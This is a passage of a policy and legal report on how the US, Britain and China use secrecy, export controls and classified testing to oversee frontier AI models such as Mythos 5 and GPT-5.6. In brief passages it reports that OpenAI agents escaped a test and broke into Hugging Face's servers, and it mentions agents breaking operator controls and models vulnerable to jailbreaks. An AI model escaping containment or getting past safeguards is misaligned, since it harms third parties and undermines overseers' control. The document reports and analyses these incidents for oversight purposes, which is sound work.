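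The decision also involved fewer officials than the process in Executive Order 14409 would have. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He may well be right about the law, but an NSA specialist might have been able to tell whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

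The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organizations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick also mentions an unexplained commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases." The annex covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Fable 5, the less dangerous product, stayed under full controls.

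On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, among other commitments. Lutnick wrote publicly, according to Fortune (2026), that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but he did not announce that the model had passed a test.

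Some later reports describe Mythos 5 as still restricted in July. This doesn't contradict the end of the export controls, because Anthropic had chosen to limit the model to selected partners before the government intervened.

### The request to OpenAI

While the Anthropic controls were in force, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. No public account of the episode describes a legal order.

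On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three versions, to about 20 customers, according to Quartz (2026). Accounts differ on how much choice the company had. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) relays OpenAI's account that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. The difference may have mattered little in practice, since a company that had asked for feedback on a customer was unlikely to ignore an objection.

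OpenAI agreed to the limited preview but objected to making this kind of government access process "the long-term default," because it kept the tools from users and cyber defenders who needed them.

The restriction ended on July 9, when the administration approved a general release. While it was in force, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick took part in the approval, and that reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. Neither he nor the officials published the standard the model had to meet.

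The 13-day restriction hurt OpenAI much less than the 18-day restriction hurt Anthropic, because OpenAI had not yet sold Sol, whereas Anthropic had to cut off existing Fable customers. The two restrictions also overlapped, so OpenAI already knew what the Commerce Department could do when it agreed to its own. RUSI describes the export directive as a reminder that officials can order companies to do what they are supposed to offer voluntarily.

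### The framework of August 2026

The White House met the August 1 deadline for its voluntary framework but kept the framework secret. It told Semafor it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days earlier, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, had listed three open questions: how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether participation was truly voluntary. The government has not fully answered any of them publicly. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that by early September the advocacy group Protect Democracy was criticizing the framework and federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it.

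De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, wrote that roughly 100 organizations had access to restricted models at the start of August, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The organizations seem to be mostly those listed in the annex to the Mythos letter. Early access is valuable because it lets a bank, for example, repair its systems before its competitors can. A small hospital or university laboratory may not know whom to ask for access.

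The NSA has a central role. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. The NSA is a sensible choice for judging attacks on networks because it carries them out and defends against them, but this also gives it a conflict of interest. If a model it tests finds an unknown flaw in a common operating system, one part of the agency will want the flaw repaired and another may want to use it. The public part of the order has no rule on whether the NSA must tell the developer.

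CAISI's role is less clear, because public accounts of the GPT-5.6 evaluation don't establish whether any of the work was classified. CAISI can test a model on unclassified tasks in an ordinary office, but it would need cleared staff and authorized computers to use the secret benchmark. OpenAI's engineers could explain how Sol worked, but CAISI could not show engineers without clearances the secret tasks that Sol had solved. De Mooy adds that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, the public stopped getting the unclassified results too.

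The government renamed several of these bodies in the autumn, after Trump began calling the technology "super intelligence." CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's AI center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices to help developers prepare for and handle incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices do not reveal the threshold for a covered model.

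In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force is to consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report is due within 120 days of the force's founding, around the start of February 2027, and there was no sign of it by early December. The report could recommend publishing more of the framework, but Clayton can also classify parts of it. On November 5 the Justice Department created a task force to work with Clayton's group against foreign manipulation, crime and fraud involving AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

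### One model's path through the process

Suppose the San Francisco developer is finishing a new model in early 2027 and finds in its own tests that the model can break into a simulated company network without help. The table shows how the public version of the process would apply to this model. The secret framework may fill some of the gaps for companies that have seen it.

| Stage | What the developer can do | What it cannot learn or contest |
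|---|---|---|
| Late in training | Run its own tests and ask whether the model is covered | Where the threshold lies, so it can't predict the answer |
| Designation | Receive the government's assessment, if officials think that appropriate | Which secret tasks the model solved; the NSA director's decision, for which the order provides no appeal |
| Government access | Ask for terms on confidentiality and intellectual property | When the 30 days begin, and what happens if officials want longer |
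| Choice of partners | Propose names | The criteria, and the reasons for refusing a customer |
| General release | Release the model, since the order requires no permit | What would satisfy officials who object |
| After release | Fix faults and argue its case | The evidence behind an export letter, if officials handle it as they did in June |

Even a favorable answer may be hard to use. If the NSA told the developer's cleared security officer that the model could combine three kinds of flaw to take over a common email server, she could not repeat this to most of the engineers who would have to change the model. To be safe, the engineers might block many harmless questions about email servers and still miss the dangerous combination. An official could write an unclassified description of the fault for them, but the order doesn't require one.

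Suppose the 30 days then run out and officials ask for two more weeks. The developer may refuse, because section 3 can't be read as authorizing a compulsory license, but that limit applies only to section 3. The Commerce Department's power comes from the 2018 export law, and the order expressly preserves existing legal authority. A developer that refused could receive a letter like Anthropic's the same evening. Waiting the two weeks would therefore be rational, even if the developer's lawyers were sure that the order didn't let the government require it.

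A larger company could ask a cabinet secretary for a meeting, as Altman did, and send engineers to Washington for as long as the review lasted. The imagined developer could probably do this too, but a company of 40 people might not be able to.

### Is a secret threshold a license without appeal?

Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Fortune that the government had created "a backdoor licensing regime" out of existing powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also calls the result an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan report both criticisms and the worry that officials could use such a system to favor some companies over others.

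The word "license" is too strong for the order as written, since a developer may decline to take part. It fits the June episodes better, because Anthropic needed an actual license and OpenAI waited for officials to approve its customers and then its general release. In some ways a formal licensing law would treat companies better. De Mooy proposes public categories of dangerous capability, written reasons for each decision, an appeal to another authority, and a rule that a model goes on sale when the review period expires unless the government invokes a specific legal power. RUSI makes a similar comparison with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models under published articles of a statute. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

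The main argument for secrecy is that a useful test of hacking ability contains knowledge of how to hack. If the benchmark includes an unpatched flaw in a router, anyone who reads the benchmark can attack that router. Hickok acknowledges that publishing the benchmark would also show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. Semafor argues that early review gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Publication would also spoil the test, because developers could train their models on the tasks or tune them to score just below the threshold.

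This is a good reason to hide the tasks and the exact score, but a much weaker reason to hide the rest. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas a model's ability to attack networks depends on the tools and instructions people give it. The amount of computation used in training isn't a good substitute either, since better methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it. The government could still publish a description such as "can break into a well-defended network without human help," which would give developers a fair idea of whether to expect a review while telling attackers almost nothing.

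Officials have already shown that they can publish a conclusion without the dangerous details behind it. On December 2 the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI developers had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The officials did not identify the encryption, but they said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). A similar notice could give a reviewed model's name, the length of the review and the result.

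Semafor also suspects that the government doesn't yet have a reliable way to judge these models. That would help explain why officials relied on negotiations in June, and it is a reason to give them time to improve their tests. But immature tests also make mistaken decisions more likely, so companies have a greater need for an appeal. An appeal need not reveal the test, because a cleared reviewer from outside the NSA and the Commerce Department could read the secret evidence and tell the developer only whether the decision stands. The reviewer would probably need authority from Congress to overrule an export letter.

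## How Britain and China keep AI work secret

Britain also tests private companies' frontier models and withholds some of the results. But it has no close equivalent of Executive Order 13526. The government sets its classifications by administrative policy, and separate criminal laws determine which leaks are crimes. China has a state secrets statute that covers much more of economic life, and its officials have reportedly begun to control where some AI researchers travel.

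### Classifications and clearances in Britain

Britain has three classifications. *Official* covers almost everything public servants write or receive at work, including routine letters, so an Official document is not classified in the American sense. Staff can add "Sensitive" to an Official document that needs more care, and documents marked this way are roughly comparable to controlled unclassified information in the United States. *Secret* is for very sensitive information whose exposure could, for example, seriously damage military operations. *Top Secret* is for information whose exposure could cause widespread loss of life or threaten the country's security.

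In Britain, whoever creates the information usually chooses its classification level, and this decision isn't reserved for a short list of officials. The policy applies to information handled for the government, so a ministry could not make a company's own model Secret just by marking it.

In Britain, a company that will keep Secret or Top Secret material on its premises needs a Facility Security Clearance, which replaced the earlier "List X" arrangement. As in the United States, the company needs a sponsor that has classified work for it. The customer then sends a security aspects letter specifying which parts of the contract are classified and at what level. The company must make a board member responsible for security and appoint a security controller to manage it day to day.

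Britain does not generally require citizenship for a security clearance. Vetting officers look mainly at how long someone has lived in the country, and they usually want about five years for regular access to Secret material. A London developer could therefore keep more of its foreign engineers on secret work than the imagined company in San Francisco. However, departments can reserve particular posts or documents for British citizens.

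### Leaks, spying and trade secrets

The Official Secrets Act 1989 deals with leaks by public servants and government contractors. It covers information about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime, and information that Britain shares with other states in confidence. For most people, prosecutors must prove that the disclosure was damaging in a way the Act defines. Members of the intelligence services, and others formally notified by ministers, commit an offence if they disclose anything about intelligence work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. The maximum sentence is two years. In 2002 the House of Lords held, in the case of the former MI5 officer David Shayler, that the Act allows no public interest defence.

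A document's marking doesn't decide whether leaking it is a crime under the 1989 Act. Suppose an engineer at the London developer adapts a model for the Ministry of Defence and tells a newspaper how often it misidentifies aircraft. She learned the figure as a government contractor and it concerns defence, so a jury would have to decide whether the leak was damaging, perhaps because it showed an enemy how to fool the system. If she instead revealed how her employer had trained its consumer chatbot, the company could sue her, but the Act would not apply.

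Spying comes under the National Security Act 2023, which replaced the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939. Two of its offences matter most for AI:

- *Protected information* (section 1). A person commits this offence by obtaining or disclosing such information for a foreign power, for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to Britain's safety or interests. The maximum sentence is life.
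- *Trade secrets* (section 2). This covers commercially valuable information that specialists in the field don't generally know and that its owner could be expected to guard. Taking or disclosing it without authority, for a foreign power, carries up to 14 years.

Section 2 almost certainly covers the weights of a closed commercial model. Britain can therefore imprison someone who steals a model for a foreign state even if the government hasn't made the model a state secret, and the company can go on selling it. But the offence doesn't cover a thief who sells the weights to a British competitor if no foreign power is involved.

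It is less clear how far Section 1 extends. Information is "protected" if someone restricts access to it to protect Britain's safety or interests, or could reasonably be expected to. It doesn't need a classification marking or to belong to the government. If a company restricted access to its model weights at the government's request, to keep them from a hostile state, prosecutors might argue that the weights were protected information. No court appears to have ruled on this for an AI model. Even if the argument succeeded, officials would not gain a general power to stop the company from publishing its own work.

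In Britain, section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 lets the patent office forbid publication of an invention in a patent application if publication might harm national security or public safety. Like an American secrecy order, this power doesn't cover a training method that nobody tries to patent.

### What the AI Security Institute publishes

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science department, tests frontier models. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It has no statutory power to demand a model and depends on companies' cooperation. Early on, it said it would publish only selected results, and would keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not game the tests.

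Its report of May 2024, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, is a good example. The institute tested five language models from major developers. It published these findings, among others:

- Several models answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctoral training.
- Some could solve simple hacking exercises of the kind set for school students, but they struggled with university-level ones.
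- All of them remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

The institute withheld the questions and identified the models only by colors. It made sense to withhold the questions for the same reasons as the American benchmark's tasks, but withholding the models' names is harder to justify. A hospital choosing a chatbot could learn that all five models had weak safeguards, but not which had the weakest. Anonymity may have made companies more willing to cooperate. The institute does not always insist on it, and a joint evaluation it published with its American counterpart in November 2024 named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

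A result can be withheld without being classified. The unpublished parts of the May 2024 work could have been Official information, a company's confidential data, Secret information, or a mixture, and readers cannot tell which from the report. The institute does not appear to have published how many evaluations it has withheld or how many it has classified.

### What can be a state secret in China

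China revised its state secrets law in February 2024, effective May 1. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have identified by legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given time. The categories include defence and diplomacy, but also "economic and social development", science and technology, and anything else the national secrecy department adds. This broad definition comes from the earlier law, as Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*. The three classification levels resemble the American ones, except that officials weigh harm to the country's "interests" as well as its security.

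The State Secrecy Bureau's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), which came into force in May 2025, sets more detailed rules on classification. National bodies draw up a catalogue for each field, listing the types of secret, their level, how long they stay secret and who may know them. An official who finds a matter in the catalogue must use the level given there. Central and provincial bodies can classify at all three levels, and city bodies at the lower two. These bodies can delegate the power, generally for up to five years, to an organization that does secret work for them. A Chinese contractor could thus make original classification decisions, whereas an American contractor can only apply decisions officials have already made.

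The rules forbid officials to classify trade secrets. They also forbid classifying information that is already lawfully public or whose spread nobody can control, which should cover the many models whose weights Chinese companies have published. *Provisions for the Protection of Trade Secrets* (Mok, 2026) reports that Chinese trade secret protection has covered data and algorithms since June 2026. A Chinese developer could therefore argue that its unpublished training method is a trade secret and so cannot be a state secret. On paper, this protects developers more clearly than the American requirement that the government own or control information before classifying it.

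In practice it may protect the developer much less. The law lists "secrets concerning science and technology" as a category, and a valuable training method could plausibly be either kind of secret. The State Secrecy Bureau's rules don't explain how to tell them apart, so officials would decide which kind it is. Separate rules on scientific secrets, issued in 2015, also appear to require individuals who produce such a secret to protect it and submit it for classification.

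If combined training data reach a certain precision or scale and meet the legal definition of a state secret, an organization covered by the rules must protect them at once and ask the responsible national body to decide their status, even if no catalogue mentions them. A hospital authority that pooled a whole province's patient records to train a medical model might have to do this. The decision could also affect the model if someone could extract the records from its weights.

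### Company licences and work secrets

The Chinese text of the 2024 law lists four kinds of secret business that require a licence (NPC Observer, 2024): handling the physical media that hold secrets, integrating secret computer systems, weapons research and production, and building secret military facilities. A developer that installed its model on a ministry's secret network would probably need the licence for computer systems, and one that built a targeting model would probably need the weapons licence. Selling an ordinary chatbot to a city government would not require either.

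The company must pass a review to get the licence, and its government customer must sign a secrecy agreement with it. If the company breaks the rules, officials can order it to correct the fault, and they can confiscate unlawful income, suspend its secret work, or lower or revoke the licence. The law divides staff in secret posts into core, important and general groups. Their employers must vet them, and if secrecy restricts their lawful rights, they are entitled to special treatment or compensation under state rules.

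*Work secrets* are matters that a public body or an organization handling state secrets produces or obtains in its work, and that are not state secrets but would do some harm if disclosed. The law leaves the details to separate rules. According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, the category applies mainly to government bodies, not to business or the public, and a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep such secrets. If an agency tested a commercial chatbot and it did badly, the results might be a work secret, and the public might never see them.

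### Travel limits on AI researchers

People in secret posts in China need approval to go abroad. For a period after they leave the job, they may not travel or take new work in breach of the rules. The 2024 law states these restrictions openly, and China has long applied similar ones to nuclear scientists and senior staff of state companies. The recent reports are unusual because they concern private companies.

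Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. Officials were choosing founders, researchers and executives for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2025 that officials were telling top AI researchers to avoid the United States, without quite forbidding it. The Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving the country while officials investigated its sale to Meta.

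On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the travel limits now covered some relatives. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chipmaking executives must get permission even for short trips.

The Chinese government does not appear to have confirmed the approval requirement for the specialists or their families. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and neither the industry ministry nor the two companies responded to its questions in May. The number of people affected is unknown. Still, three established outlets have reported related measures over two years, so some limits likely exist.

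In July, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced one official measure, which took effect on September 15. The regulation lets authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export or technology transfer rules and may thereby endanger industrial or technological security. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* points out that the regulation sets no time limit on such bans and doesn't directly restrict travel by researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), authorities may also decline to notify the person if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might learn of a ban only at the airport.

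China's immigration authority told Global Times (2026) that the rules would not restrict travelers' normal activities. This is believable for tourists, but it offers little reassurance to an engineer whose normal activities include discussing unpublished methods with foreign colleagues. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said in a report carried by ETV Bharat that national security is now defined so broadly that people could easily face bans without even the basic protections in the text.

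The basis for the approvals that Bloomberg described in May is unclear. It can't be the new regulation, which came later and applies to people who have broken a rule, not to everyone with valuable knowledge. The state secrets law would explain the approvals if officials had placed these researchers in secret posts. Otherwise, officials may be relying on a general power in China's 2012 exit law to stop people from leaving if they might endanger national security, or on informal instructions that a company would be unwise to ignore.

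Travel limits make the most sense for protecting algorithmic secrets, since a researcher can carry a method abroad in her head even if her company has published its weights. The Straits Times article warns that the limits may lead ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to restrict.

### Three questions compared

| | United States | Britain | China |
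|---|---|---|---|
| Can privately produced information become a state secret? | Generally only if the government owns or controls it; nuclear weapons information is the main exception | No general power; officials can block publication of a patent application | The rules exclude trade secrets, but officials decide what counts as one |
| Who decides? | Officials with original classification authority | Usually whoever creates the information for the government | Authorized state bodies and organizations to which they delegate |
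| Can anyone contest it? | Authorized holders, inside the executive branch | Staff internally; people refused information, before a tribunal; defendants, before a jury | State bodies and organizations that handle the secret; the secrecy authorities settle disputes |

Britain and China differ most when someone is accused of a leak. In most British cases, a jury hears evidence on whether the disclosure was damaging, and it may disagree with the government. In China, under article 53 of the secrecy law reproduced by NPC Observer, the national or provincial secrecy department decides whether the leaked material was a state secret and at what level. The law lets officials discipline people who classify too much if this has serious consequences, but neither it nor the 2025 rules set out a procedure for a private engineer to challenge the department's finding.

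Outsiders in Britain have more options. If the science department refuses to release a test report, the person who requested it can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. But the government can argue that the report concerns national security, and the exemption for information from the intelligence agencies is absolute.

China may not need to classify private models to control them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the government can steer developers through licensing, data rules, state purchasing and access to computing power, and that taking over the companies could drive away the researchers it needs. This argument is persuasive, and the travel limits are consistent with it. But the essay goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence of deep military involvement by Chinese AI companies. Reuters reported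 in June 2025 that a senior US official had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services. The official offered no public proof, and the armed forces can run DeepSeek's published weights without the company's help.

As of December 2026, there is no public record of a government classifying a commercial model. This is particularly weak evidence that China has not done so, because its catalogues of state secrets can themselves be secret. A catalogue could already list AI training methods, and a developer without permission to see it would be unable to check.

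## What outside researchers, Congress and the courts can still see

An engineer in China has no clear way to challenge a secrecy decision, but an outsider in the United States can test a model herself, request government records, write to a member of Congress, or sue. Classification weakens all of these options, but in different ways.

### Three attempts to check one safety claim

Suppose the San Francisco developer announces that a training method stops its model from attacking any computer the user hasn't named as a target. The NSA tests the model on secret tasks, and three outside teams also want to know whether the method works.

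| | Evaluator without a clearance | Cleared evaluator | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An unreleased version, if the developer agrees | The version the government tests | The public version, or an open-weight substitute |
| Tasks | Its own | The government's secret ones | Its own, based on what the developer has published |
| If the method fails | Can publish, within its agreement with the developer | Tells the agency, and needs approval to tell anyone else | Can publish, but the developer may reply that it tested a different model |
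| Can non-citizens take part? | Usually, unless an export order applies | Hardly ever | Usually, unless an export order applies |

The cleared evaluator would have the best evidence but would be the least free to discuss it. If she found the method failed on one kind of router, she could not tell the university group which kind to try. The group might run hundreds of tests, find no failures, and publish a paper she knew was wrong.

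Evaluators without clearances can still learn a lot if the developer lets them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the groups worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and published their analysis on August 26, roughly six weeks after the incident. If the agents had escaped from a secret government exercise, officials would probably have classified the transcripts, and neither group could have published its analysis without permission.

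### What a clearance costs a researcher

People who receive access to compartmented intelligence agree to prepublication review. For the rest of their lives, they must show the government anything they write that touches on the subject before they show it to a publisher. Someone with an ordinary Secret clearance only has to keep the secrets and ask an official when unsure whether something is classified.

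Courts enforce these agreements strictly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by five former officials who said the review system was vague and slow.

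Prepublication review would be a particular problem for AI researchers, because a reviewer may struggle to tell whether a general paper on how models find software flaws draws on a secret benchmark. A delay of a few months could also make the paper obsolete. Academics who depend on publishing have good reason to refuse a clearance, so most cleared evaluators will probably already work for the government or its contractors.

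### The rule that research should be classified or open

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of 1985 gives university researchers some protection. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, not proprietary work or product development. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, and no later president appears to have withdrawn it.

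This rule stops an agency from quietly asking a professor to leave out an awkward result. The agency must have the result formally classified instead. But the rule could encourage officials to classify a whole project when a short delay would be enough.

NSDD-189 covers much less of AI research than it would have in 1985, because companies now do most of the frontier work with their own money. It also makes an exception for statutory restrictions, such as those in export law. It protects a researcher's freedom to publish but doesn't entitle her to access the models she wants to study. While the June export order was in force, a foreign doctoral student would have needed a license to use Fable 5, even for research that her university was free to publish.

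### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

Anyone may request federal agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 1 lets an agency withhold records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. A judge may read the records in private but usually gives a lot of weight to the agency's explanation.

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers classified information. Intelligence agencies often also cite Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects. According to a Justice Department summary of a 2025 ruling on intelligence records, the judge treated both exemptions as raising the same question, whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. Declassifying a record might therefore not be enough to release it.

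In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sought NSA records on the agency's use of AI, including studies and roadmaps that officials had proudly mentioned in public. The ACLU of Florida complained that the government had released none of the documents, even in redacted form.

Protect Democracy's suit over the White House's AI testing framework is a better test of the law because the group asked for less. It requested the framework on August 7, 2026, and sued four agencies on September 1. In its complaint, the group seeks the framework's text, participants and legal basis, and expressly excludes the classified benchmark and threshold. It relied on a White House official who reportedly told journalists that officials would not "broadcast" details "to everyone" just because they were unclassified.

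The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. The fullest account of the refusal comes from a small outlet, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which links to the government's letter of October 30. The government withheld every page of the 30 records it found:

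- The framework itself, seven pages dated July 31. The government cited Exemptions 1 and 3, and also Exemption 5, which covers legal advice, internal deliberation and presidential communications.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24. The government identified this as the record on the framework's legal authority, and withheld it under Exemption 5.
- Emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. These 28 records run to 46 pages. The government cited Exemptions 1 and 3, and Exemption 4 for confidential business information.

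The Exemption 1 claim over the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. He may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 permits classification after a FOIA request, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official. The harm predicted in the letter, "grave damage to national security", also matches none of the order's three levels. This may just be loose drafting, but a judge could reasonably ask who classified the framework, when, and at what level.

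The government's other claims vary in strength. For Exemption 3, it relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information that companies share with the government but doesn't fit rules that officials wrote themselves well. The government has a better argument for withholding the partners' names. It says they come from confidential customer lists, and thieves would like to know who holds a powerful hacking tool. The presidential communications privilege could be the hardest claim to defeat. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* notes that courts have treated this privilege as harder to overcome than others. But Protect Democracy can answer that the framework is a finished set of rules, which officials have already shared with companies.

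As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

### What Congress learns and what members may say

Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office and don't need clearances, but their staff do. What a member sees depends mostly on committee assignments. The intelligence committees see the most, but the government may brief only eight leaders on a covert operation or a waived special access program. Hickok points out that Executive Order 14409 does not require unclassified summaries for Congress or give GAO any role, so committees that want to know how the NSA sets its threshold have to ask.

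The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for it. But either chamber can discipline its members for revealing secrets, and an agency may share less with a member who does. Members therefore tend to make short statements that outsiders cannot check, like Senator Warner's claim in June about Mythos and classified systems.

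Members can also question companies, and the president has now made this harder. On November 20, 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, he signed Executive Order 14438, the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) quotes its main provisions:

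- Contractors and subcontractors must "immediately" notify the White House and the contracting agency of any congressional request "respecting the contractors' communications or work with the executive branch."
- They must follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege.
- If a contractor doesn't comply, agencies must consider whether to act, which could mean ending its contracts or barring it from new ones.

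Executive privilege is separate from classification. It protects confidential discussions and advice in the executive branch, so the White House can invoke it over messages that contain no classified information.

The executive order gives contractors a much broader duty to notify than to withhold. The duty to notify covers requests that were already pending, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026). Arnold & Porter adds that the order doesn't define "congressional request", so even an informal question from one member of Congress might count. The duty to withhold applies only to privileged communications, not to every record of a contract, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress*.

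If a congressional committee asked OpenAI about the review of GPT-5.6, the company would probably have to tell the White House, because it is a defense contractor. It could still hand over its own test results, unless classification or some other rule prevented it. Its messages with cabinet members would be harder to obtain. In August the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that executive privilege can cover presidential communications with private advisers if they are confidential, concern official presidential decisions, and involve or reflect communications with the president or his direct advisers. Altman's talks with the Treasury secretary might qualify, but an engineer's emails to CAISI about a failed test probably would not.

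The order doesn't protect a company that defies a subpoena from contempt proceedings. Earlier that week, the White House counsel also told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026).

Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege, and it is reasonable for a contractor to check before disclosing a president's private discussions to Congress. But the order requires notice even when a request has nothing to do with privileged material, so the White House would learn what a committee was investigating before the committee had any answers. An AI company that needs export licenses and secret contracts would also be reluctant to answer quickly.

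### State secrets in court

In a civil case, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would reveal something harmful to national security. If there is, the judge must exclude the evidence, however much the other side needs it, and may have to dismiss the case.

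The leading precedent on withholding military secrets from courts is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians died when a bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and seemed to contain no technical details of the equipment.

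If a small security company sued because it thought officials had kept it off the list of trusted partners to favor a rival, it would need the records of how they chose. The government could claim the state secrets privilege over those records. A criminal defendant would be better off, because the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets the judge approve an unclassified summary as a substitute for classified evidence. If the government won't provide evidence that the defense needs, the judge can dismiss the charges.

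A national security dispute does not always depend on secret evidence. Much of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, for example, took place in contract talks and public statements. But courts may defer to the government even when it does not claim the state secrets privilege. Early in the case, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the supply chain designations, citing deference to military decisions during the conflict with Iran, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*.

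### Lawful channels for employees

A cleared engineer who thinks a secret test report hides a danger cannot legally give it to a newspaper, but she can go to an agency's inspector general, who has cleared investigators. For intelligence work, a 1998 law also provides a route to Congress. If she reports an "urgent concern", the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The law covers serious abuses and violations, but not differences of opinion on policy. The NSA could argue that a dispute over whether a model is safe enough to release is a difference of opinion.

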